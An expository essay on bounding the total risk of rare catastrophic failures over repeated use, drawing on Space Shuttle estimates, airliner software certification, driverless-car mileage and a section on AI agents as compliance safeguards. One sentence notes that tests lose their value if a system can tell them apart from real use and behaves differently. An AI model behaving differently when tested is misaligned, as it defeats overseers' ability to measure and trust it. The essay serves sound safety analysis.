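# Bounding the total risk of catastrophe from rare failures under repeated use

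## How small failure probabilities add up over repeated use

Reliability engineering studies how systems fail and how often. Part of the field deals with failures that are very unlikely on any given day but unacceptable even once, such as an airliner crash or a reactor meltdown. Assessing these risks requires knowing how many flights or days there will be, as well as the risk of each one. The *total risk* is the probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole period of use. It can be high even when the risk of each use is tiny, and the evidence that it is low is usually limited. It is an open question whether anyone can bound the total risk when the main protection is that a person or an AI system follows the rules.

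### Adding up a risk

Write p for the *per-use failure probability*, the chance that one use (a flight, a query to a chatbot) ends in the failure in question. The chance that the use goes well is 1 − p. If the outcome of one use has no bearing on the next, the chance that n uses all go well is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one failure:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

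If p is one in a million and n is a million, the chance of no failure is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 0.37, so the total risk is about 63%. A million uses produce one failure on average, but some runs of that length have two or three, and about 37% have none.

If each of n uses has an independent probability p of failure and np is small, the chance of at least one failure is very nearly np. A thousand uses at one in a million each carry a total risk of about 0.1%. Even if failures aren't independent, the total risk can't exceed np, the sum of the separate risks. If a hidden fault makes failures cluster without changing p, the chance of at least one failure goes down and the number that occur together goes up.

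Some systems run continuously and have no natural unit of use. For them engineers work with the *hazard rate*, written h(t): the chance of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To get from the hazard rate to the total risk, cut the period into very short slices of length dt. The chance of getting through one slice is 1 − h(t)dt, which for a short enough slice equals e^(−h(t)dt). Multiplying the slices together adds up the exponents, and the sum of all the h(t)dt is an integral. That integral is the *cumulative hazard*, H:

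total risk = 1 − exp(−H), where H = ∫ h(t) dt over the whole period

A hazard rate of 1% a year for a century gives H = 1 and a total risk of 63%. (Counting year by year with the first formula gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%.) The million uses gave the same answer because their risks also added up to 1. The total risk depends only on H, not on how the risk is spread over time. H is not a probability and can exceed 1.

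Hazard rates seldom stay constant. Many machines fail often when new, then rarely, then often again as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. An average such as "one failure in 2,000 hours" usually describes the flat middle of the curve, so it understates the risk for new or worn machines.

### When a ceiling can hold for ever

If a system runs with no end date, any constant hazard rate above zero drives the total risk of failure towards 100%. The total risk stays below 100% only if the rate falls fast enough. If pₙ is the chance of failure in period n, given no earlier failure, and each pₙ is below 1, then the chance of never failing is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

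The proof uses logarithms. Since −ln(1 − p) is at least p, the logarithm of the product goes to minus infinity if the p's sum to infinity, so the product goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the p's eventually stay below one half, where −ln(1 − p) is at most 2p, so the logarithm stays finite and the product stays positive.

Suppose the annual risk is 1% for the first decade and halves with each new decade. The annual risks add up to 0.1 over the first decade, 0.05 over the second, 0.025 over the third and so on, which sum to 0.2. The total risk then never exceeds about 18%, however long the system runs.

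If the same risk falls as before but never below a floor of 1 in 10,000 a year, the sum no longer converges and the total risk has no ceiling below 1. The floor hardly matters over a century, when it adds at most 0.01 to H, but over ten thousand years it adds 1. A risk of 1% in the first year, 1%/2 in the second and 1%/3 in the third also has an infinite sum, yet the total risk would take something like 10^30 years to reach one half. Whether the sum converges therefore matters only over unlimited time. For any period that people plan for, the size of the sum matters, and a finite sum can still be far too large. In the extreme case, called fault-freeness, the system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure, so every term is zero.

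### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a real system whose hazard rate changed, and that rate was estimated both in advance and in retrospect. According to NASA's *The Space Shuttle*, it flew 135 missions between April 1981 and July 2011, two of which ended with the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists the causes as a failed booster seal for Challenger in January 1986 and damage from debris during ascent for Columbia in February 2003.

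Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman compared the two estimates in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. His own estimate of the chance of failure was close to the engineers', on the order of one per cent, and for the main engines alone he saw no grounds for guessing below 1 in 500 per mission.

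A quarter of a century later, a NASA analyst used the risk model that the agency had built up over 30 years of flying to calculate what the risk had been at each milestone in the programme (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by STS-133, in the programme's last year. A *Florida Today* article reposted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly worse odds for the early years, 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, but it probably describes an earlier version of the study. By either account, the managers had underestimated the risk of the first flight by a factor of more than 8,000.

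The first formula turns each estimate into a prediction for 135 flights, on the assumption that the rate had held throughout:

| Risk per flight | Whose estimate | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers, before Challenger | 0.001 | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, before Challenger | 1.4 | 74% |
| 1 in 90 | NASA in retrospect, for the last flights | 1.5 | 78% |
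| 1 in 12 | NASA in retrospect, for the first flight | 11 | over 99.99% |

Two losses in 135 flights is an average of 1 in 68, which lies between the retrospective figures for the start and end of the program. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The flight record does not prove the retrospective figures right. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights is about two, and there was one, on the 25th. The chance of one loss or none at that risk is more than a third, so the record fits the estimate, but it would also fit many others.

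Hamlin also found that the rate changed in steps rather than falling smoothly, with almost no improvement over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) quantifies the steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

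Earlier rocket flights seem to have given NASA some basis for estimating the Shuttle's risk, although a manager of the programme told *Florida Today* that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Feynman reported that the range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25, and each Shuttle carried two such rockets. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fair for a mature design. NASA officials set this history aside because those rockets had carried no people. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

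Even a careful analysis would have underestimated the risk, though. Benjamin and his co-authors estimate that just before the Challenger flight the actual risk was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have found, because such an assessment adds up only the accident sequences that analysts have thought of. They see the same pattern in nuclear power. The first full study of reactor risk predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but the world had three in about 15,000.

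Benjamin and colleagues also found that a launch vehicle's chance of loss typically halves in about 40 flights. If the chance started at 1 in 12 and kept falling at that rate forever, the chances for all flights would add up to a finite sum, 4.8, but the ceiling on total risk would still be 99%. They attribute the decline to operators removing each hidden danger as soon as it is discovered. If operators discover a danger only through a catastrophe, removing it comes too late to lower the ceiling.

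### What a clean record can prove

When Challenger lifted off, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Statisticians have a simple rule for what a record of *failure-free operation* like this says about p. Suppose n uses have gone by without a failure. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with such luck is the one for which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

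(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, n uses without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on p, the probability of failure per use. If p were higher than this bound, n uses would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, which would require a prior distribution for p. A single failure in the n uses raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

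For the Shuttle's 24 flights without a loss, the bound is 3/24, or 1 in 8, so that record did not rule out a risk of 1 in 12. To support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

Bounding the total risk requires an even longer failure-free record. If each use fails with probability p, the total risk over N future uses is at most about Np, so keeping it below 1% requires p to be below 0.01/N. After n uses without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n, so n must be about 300N. A system meant to run for one year therefore needs 300 years of failure-free operation at the same rate of use. If the record is only as long as the planned use, the total risk could still be as high as 95%.

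These numbers also assume that past and future uses are alike, that the system does not change, and that somebody notices every failure. The Shuttle's record fell short on all three, and NASA also mistook warnings in it for reassurance. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. After one such flight, officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. He argued that a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor left, because its design has already failed.

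### Barriers, and who or what they depend on

Few systems can complete 300 N uses without a failure, so designers add protections and multiply their failure probabilities. If each of two protections fails on 1 occasion in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on 1 in a million. This figure is too low if the protections are subject to *common-mode failure*, in which several copies, backups or barriers fail together from one shared cause. For example, a power cut stops two mains-powered alarm clocks at once. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both protections, the chance of losing both is closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in a million.

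The Shuttle's computers are another example. In September 1981, the crew of the second flight was practising an emergency landing in the simulator when all four primary flight computers locked up. They ran the same program, and an unusual sequence of simulated engine failures triggered the same error in each. Orr recounts that the crew recovered by switching to the separate Backup Flight System. The error had also been in the software on the first flight, five months earlier.

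Protections also differ in whether they need anyone's cooperation. A *compliance safeguard* works only if a person or an AI system chooses to follow a rule or procedure. A speed-limit sign, for example, doesn't slow a driver who ignores it. An *enforced barrier* works whether or not anyone complies, like the switch that cuts a microwave oven's power when the door opens. Enforced barriers fail too, since switches stick and software has bugs, but a manufacturer can test a door switch a hundred thousand times and expect it to behave much the same in a kitchen. Compliance is harder to predict from tests because it depends on judgement, pressure and what others are getting away with, and these may be at their worst when the rule matters most.

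Feynman's account of the Shuttle's main engines describes how one certification rule was weakened. The original rule allowed a part to fly for a given time only if two samples had each run for twice that time without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit became the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack, which removed the factor of two. The definition of failure then changed as well. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, counts a crack as a failure, but the Shuttle's revised criterion counted only a blade that had broken right through. No engine had ever failed by that criterion, even though blades had cracked, so the clean record depended on how failure was defined.

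### Uses and failures of an AI system

To apply the formulas to an AI system, one must first define what counts as a failure and how to measure use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it states a definition of failure and a range of operating conditions, and rests on evidence gathered under those conditions. They suggest measuring use in miles for a driverless car, and in task-hours or tool calls for other systems. A tool call is one occasion on which a model operates an outside program.

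One use of a chatbot is naturally one query, while one use of an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, is one run from start to finish. The choice of unit does not affect the total risk as long as p and n refer to the same unit, but it can change p a lot. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls per run, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The chance of disaster is then about 1 in 5,000 per run, and at 10,000 runs a day, the chance of at least one disaster on the first day is about 86%.

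Pan and his co-authors observe that reports of AI incidents rarely include how much the systems were used, so nobody can turn them into rates. They show why this matters using 479 occasions on which four companies' test cars dropped out of self-driving mode on Californian roads. The companies rank differently after accounting for mileage. The events also clustered for two of the four companies, whose monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. This is a reason to distrust narrow error bars on any such rate.

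Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. Pan and colleagues include unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and unsafe use of tools, even when the final answer is correct, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that it cannot handle a task and hands over to a person. This definition suits everyday reliability but is too broad for catastrophe. Most violations by agents do little harm, as Pan and colleagues note, and a few could be disastrous. The *violation rate*, the share of runs or opportunities in which an AI system breaks a rule it was given, is therefore not p. To get p, one must multiply the violation rate by the fraction of violations that end in catastrophe, which is usually the least known number in the calculation. Violations are still worth counting because, like cracks in turbine blades, they are common enough to measure.

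The distinction between compliance and enforcement also applies to agents. An instruction in an agent's prompt or a trained disposition is a compliance safeguard, while a withheld permission is an enforced barrier. Pan and his co-authors recommend writing an agent's instructions as carefully as one would for a junior operator, but limiting its access as one would for an untrusted account, with checks that the agent cannot waive. They also caution against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model, because experiments have found they tend to fail together.

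Evidence about an AI system also goes out of date quickly. When a developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools, results from the old configuration may no longer hold, and the affected parts need testing again. In the rule of three, n goes back towards zero unless someone can show that the change was harmless. A version that answers a hundred million queries before it is replaced would need 30 billion failure-free test queries to meet the 1% standard over that period.

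## Airliner software and the target of one failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft regulators set a target of one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour for any system failure that could destroy an airliner. Engineers can support a figure that small for hardware because they can measure how often separate parts fail and multiply the results. Software has no parts that wear out, and in 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that no practical amount of testing could show that a program meets the target. Airliners have still flown with such software for decades, with a good safety record. The disagreement is about what, other than testing, justifies the claim that the software meets the target.

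### Where the number comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the target in advisory circular 25.1309, which describes how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. The current edition, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by severity and sets a maximum average probability for each class. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, that one or more failures can cause.

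| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 |

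"Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the failure condition to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't meet the rule just by making one part very reliable.

According to the FAA, the one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, so they set a combined limit of 10^-7 per hour for all systems. Checking that the total risk from every hazard stayed below this limit proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

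The computer scientist John Rushby describes another derivation of the target, based on the size and life of a fleet (Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If all 100 conditions occur at the limit of 10^-9 per hour, the cumulative hazard is 10^7 × 100 × 10^-9 = 1, and the total risk is 63%. The total risk from a single condition at the limit is only 1%. A catastrophe from any of the 100 conditions is therefore unlikely over the life of the fleet only if most of them are well below their limits.

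Fleets have also grown, and Rushby notes that recent types have production runs in the thousands and fly more hours than the derivation assumes. If 5,000 aircraft flew the schedule above, they would accumulate about 500 million hours, and a single failure condition at the limit would have a 39% chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet. The FAA has kept the figure because it judges that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement rather than goals for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

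Other industries state their targets in different units. For electronic safety equipment in industrial plants, the strictest reliability level in the international standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than 10^-8 failures per hour of continuous operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the corresponding limit for equipment that acts only when called upon as 10^-4 per demand. The target in the American code for highway bridges is a chance of about 1 in 4,300 that a main girder proves too weak during a 75-year life, or about 3.5 × 10^-10 per hour. The European aviation regulator plans to apply the airliner figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

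### How a calculation reaches 10^-9

Engineers estimate how often a hydraulic system will fail by combining measured failure rates, rather than by running it for a billion hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure is present at most one-thousandth of the time, and a second failure, which is catastrophic only in combination with the first, occurs at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. Multiplying the two gives a catastrophic failure rate of at most 10^-9 per hour. Earlier rules allowed manufacturers to certify aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one more could cause a disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that accompanies the new circular, tightened the limits on such pairs.

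The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots or mechanics. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, the safety analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. A safeguard that depends on the crew's response can therefore be treated as never failing, in a calculation that otherwise considers probabilities as small as one in a billion.

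Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts does not work for software. Copies of a program fail together, as the Shuttle's four primary computers did, and Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written versions would fail independently. The remaining direct way to estimate the failure rate is to test the finished program.

### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begin by asking how a program can have a failure rate at all, since it always handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly. The randomness comes from the inputs, because nobody knows when the aircraft will meet conditions that trigger a fault. If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure and the program receives K inputs per hour, the program behaves as if it had a constant hazard rate of Kp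 per hour.

If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 10^-9 for a 10-hour mission, a system that just meets it has a mean time to failure of 10 ÷ 10^-9, or 10^10 hours. Testing several copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
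| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli's requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's, since a failure probability of 10^-9 over ten hours is 10^-10 per hour. Meeting the FAA's figure would take a tenth as much testing time, but that is still 11 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

A single failure is also weak evidence. Suppose the testers set the pass mark so that a system meeting the requirement has a 5% chance of being rejected. If they stop at the first failure, a system ten times worse will pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to 1 or 2%, but the test then takes an expected 342 years, even with 10,000 copies.

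Testers could instead run a test that must finish without a failure. By the rule of three, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10^-9 per hour. The hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft would fly a sixth of those hours in its lifetime, and it would be carrying passengers during them.

### Why fixing bugs does not rescue the estimate

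These calculations assume the program is finished, but in practice programmers find and fix the fault behind each failure, then test again. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions to predict the latest version's rate before that version has been tested at length. If the rate falls steeply with each fix, the curve might seem to show that the program meets the target long before direct testing could.

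Butler and Finelli tried this with data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected on six programs. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on about 1 input in 1,300 after six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates implies that each fix divides the rate by about four.

A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours, so a mission risk of 10^-9 requires a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If A1 kept improving at the same pace, it would reach that probability after 23 fixes. But programmers can't fix a bug until it causes a failure. The model predicts that the 23rd bug would cause a failure on about one input in 10^14, which would take about 340,000 years to occur at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug that needed fixing would range from 45,000 to 680,000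 years.

The problem extends beyond A1. Before the curve can drop to the target, testers must find and remove a bug that occurs only a few times more often than the target allows. Waiting for that bug to appear takes almost as long as testing the finished program. The calculation also favors the model by assuming that a trend seen down to 1 failure in 1,300 inputs continues for another eleven orders of magnitude.

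### Systems used rarely and tested quickly

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The expected time until a test finds a failure is

test time = (inputs per mission × time to test one input) ÷ allowed failure probability

Testing takes less time if a system receives few inputs and each test is fast. They considered a test that takes a tenth of a second, keeping the limit of 10^-9 per ten hours. At ten inputs a second, the expected testing time is again 1.1 million years. It falls to 32 years at one input an hour, 16 months at one a day and 16 days at one a month.

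They did not think that this helped with aircraft, because flight controls need ten inputs a second. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Faster testing is not enough for the growth models either. With one input a minute, tests a thousand times faster than real use and a target of 10^-9 per hour, the last bug in A1 would still take 42 years to appear.

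Some uses of AI resemble the exception. A power company might consult a model once a day about whether to start a reserve generator, which comes to 3,650 times in ten years. Showing that the total risk of a disastrous answer is below 1% takes about 300 times as many failure-free tests, or 1.1 million. Many copies of the model working in parallel could finish these tests quickly if a program can score the answers. But if a company runs an agent 10,000 times a day and each run lasts an hour, meeting the same limit for one year of use takes 1.1 billion test runs, or 125,000 years of computer time, not counting the time needed to judge the results.

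Infrequent use is not enough, though. A system reserved for emergencies is rarely used, but its inputs will be unusual, and a tester may not think to imitate them. The tests also lose their value if the system can distinguish them from real use and behaves differently, or if an attacker chooses the real inputs.

### What a clean record should make one believe

Butler and Finelli asked how a test would turn out if the failure rate were at a given level. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software-reliability researchers in London, instead asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how confident someone should be about the future after seeing a system run without failure. They concluded that an observer with no strong opinion beforehand should give only about even odds that the system will run for as long again without failing.

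The derivation is short if one counts uses rather than hours. Let the observer start with a uniform prior, in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n uses without failure is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p gives

P(n uses without failure) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m uses without failure is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance of m more successes for someone who has already seen n:

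P(m more without failure, given n) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is very close to one half. For a 99% chance of getting through m future uses, n must be about 99m. The rule of three gave 300 times the planned use because it uses a value of p near the top of the plausible range, whereas the Bayesian calculation averages over the whole range.

A uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic for a carefully engineered product. It puts 99.9% of the probability on failure rates above 1 in 1,000, and few people who work on flight controls start from that assumption. But the predicted risk depends heavily on which prior replaces it. Suppose the observer gives a 50% chance that the program has no faults and spreads the other 50% uniformly over failure rates, as before. After 1,000 uses without failure, the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 is about 0.05%,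 compared with 50% under the purely uniform prior. If the observer keeps the 50% chance of no faults but believes a faulty program would fail about once in 1,000 uses, the same record leaves a 17% chance of failure.

All three observers have seen the same 1,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who believes in extreme reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have held most of that belief before the testing began. The case for airliner software therefore depends on whether its certification can justify that initial belief.

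### What certification relies on instead

The FAA agrees that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It accepts *development assurance* instead, a set of disciplined methods for preventing and catching mistakes. These methods become more rigorous as the consequences of failure get worse. The industry's guidelines for software are called DO-178. The edition Rushby describes, DO-178B, sets 66 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Developers must be able to trace every requirement through to code and tests, and people outside the development team must check some of the work.

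The argument for this approach is that it seems to work. When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Computerised ground warnings had also made flying safer by largely ending the accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into terrain. Those accidents had accounted for half of all aviation deaths. Rushby credits the guidelines, but also thorough accident investigation, slow change between generations of aircraft, and the safety culture of a small number of experienced companies. A newcomer would not acquire all of these by following DO-178 exactly.

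That record is substantial evidence about airliner software as a group. Thirty million hours without a crash due to software would support an overall rate below 10^-7 per hour, the Concorde budget for all systems. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in one year. The record is much weaker evidence about a particular new program, which may differ from its predecessors in ways that affect its risk of failure. It has also worsened since. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software responded to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) had already identified wrong requirements as apparently the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, and checking code against its requirements does not find those.

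Service history is just as hard to transfer when an old program is used in a new setting. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, not merely a similar one. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. If past users never sent the combination of inputs that switches the mode on, the service history will show no such failures, but the program will sometimes fail in a new installation that occasionally sends that combination. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

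Critics mainly object that no one has shown how following a development process achieves a particular failure rate. Rushby asks how the eight objectives that Level B adds to Level C lower the rate from 10^-5 to 10^-7 per hour. The further reduction to 10^-9 rests on a single extra requirement, that tests show each condition in a branching decision to affect the outcome by itself. These tests cover the structure of the code and are not a random sample of flights, so they don't measure a failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood find the same gap in IEC 61508, which sets a reliability target for a safety function but only recommends development methods for the software that carries it out. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated that the software met the target. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can compare development methods only on programs that fail often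 enough to observe, and the method that performs best on those programs may not be the best at reaching 10^-9.

Littlewood later proposed a way to connect process and probability, which Rushby develops. Careful development is an attempt to make a program fault-free, so an assessor can ask how likely it is that the attempt succeeded. A fault-free program never fails, and therefore

P(the program ever fails) ≤ P(the program contains a fault)

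The right-hand side does not grow with use. If an assessor is justifiably 99% sure that a program is fault-free, its total risk is at most 1% however long it flies. A rate of 10^-9 per hour gives the same bound for a single failure condition over the 10 million hours of Rushby's small fleet, but a higher bound for a larger fleet.

The 99% is hard to justify. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem, and asking what share of them would be perfect. No one can count these programs, so the figure remains a judgement, although a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification can support that judgement. He expects such claims mainly for small, simple programs that monitor or back up a more complicated one, and only where the safety analysis has got their requirements right.

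## Driverless cars and the gradual widening of use

As with airliner software, no practical amount of testing can show that driverless cars are safe enough. Their developers also have less other evidence to rely on, because much of the software learns from data and is hard to verify by conventional methods. Developers therefore tend to start with a few cars and add more while the record stays clean. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for calculating how much further use a clean record supports. The result depends heavily on how confident someone can be, before the first trip, that the software has no dangerous fault.

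### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the standard calculation of how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Driving in the United States kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must cover about 275 million miles without a death before the 95% upper bound on its death rate falls to the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

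A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Passing would also prove little, since the human rate is an average over good and bad drivers, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

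Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In July 2025 it announced that it had passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 deaths over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Even a record of no deaths in 100 million miles would be compatible with a death rate nearly three times the human one.

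The same mileage gives much better evidence about common events. If some type of crash happens a hundred times as often as a death, a hundredth of the distance is enough for the same comparison. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, but deaths need not fall in the same proportion. A car that avoids everyday collisions could still fail in a rare and deadly situation. Bishop and colleagues raise the same doubt about near misses and handovers to a human driver, which are easy to count but uncertain as a guide to accidents.

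Matching human drivers would also leave the total risk high. At the human death rate, a million cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would have about 109 deaths a year. Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming instead, for example, that a fleet has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident caused by its self-driving software. This is a limit on the total risk over a short period, and a developer can support it with far less driving.

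### The chance that there is no fault

The new claim builds on the idea of fault-freeness. Let f be the probability that the software is fault-free, and let q be its probability of failure per use if it is not. The chance of getting through n independent uses is then

P(no failure in n uses) = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving f as the lasting floor on survival described in the previous section. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this formula explains how airliner certification can work.

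The floor gives the first passengers little reassurance if the faulty case is bad enough. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which group a new type belongs to faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

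A record of safe flights reduces this risk quickly, because an aircraft that crashes on average once in a hundred flights has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 safely. Using the record requires Bayes' rule and an assumption about q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid guessing q by using the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

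### The least favourable fault

Suppose the system has completed r uses without failure and its operators plan m more. If the uses are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(m more without failure, given r) = [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^(r + m)] ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^r]

If q is close to 1, the prediction is good, because faulty software would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record means the software is probably fault-free. The prediction is also good if q is close to 0, because even faulty software will probably survive the next m uses. The worst value lies in between, where a fault causes failures rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to cause one soon. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the probability of faulty software over many values of q can't give a worse prediction than putting all of it on the worst value.

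The worst case has a simple solution when m equals r. Write x for (1 − q)^r, the chance that faulty software would have produced the clean record. The prediction becomes

[f + (1 − f)x²] ÷ [f + (1 − f)x]

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives (1 − f)x² + 2fx − f = 0, whose positive solution is x = √f/(1 + √f). At that point the prediction equals 2x, so

lowest chance of r more uses without failure = 2√f/(1 + √f)

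For f = 0.9, x is about 0.487 and the chance of getting through another r uses without failure is at least 97.4%. The fault that gives this minimum causes a failure about once in 1.4r uses. For another 10r uses, solving the same kind of equation numerically gives a chance of at least 92.7%, and the worst-case fault causes a failure less often, about once in 4r uses. As m grows without limit, the guaranteed chance falls towards 90%.

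For f = 0.5, the worst case is a 17% chance of failure, almost exactly what the previous section's third observer was left with.

Bishop and colleagues turn the calculation round and ask how large f must be to support a given claim:

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | f needed for 90% confidence of no accident | f needed for 95% | f needed for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
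| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
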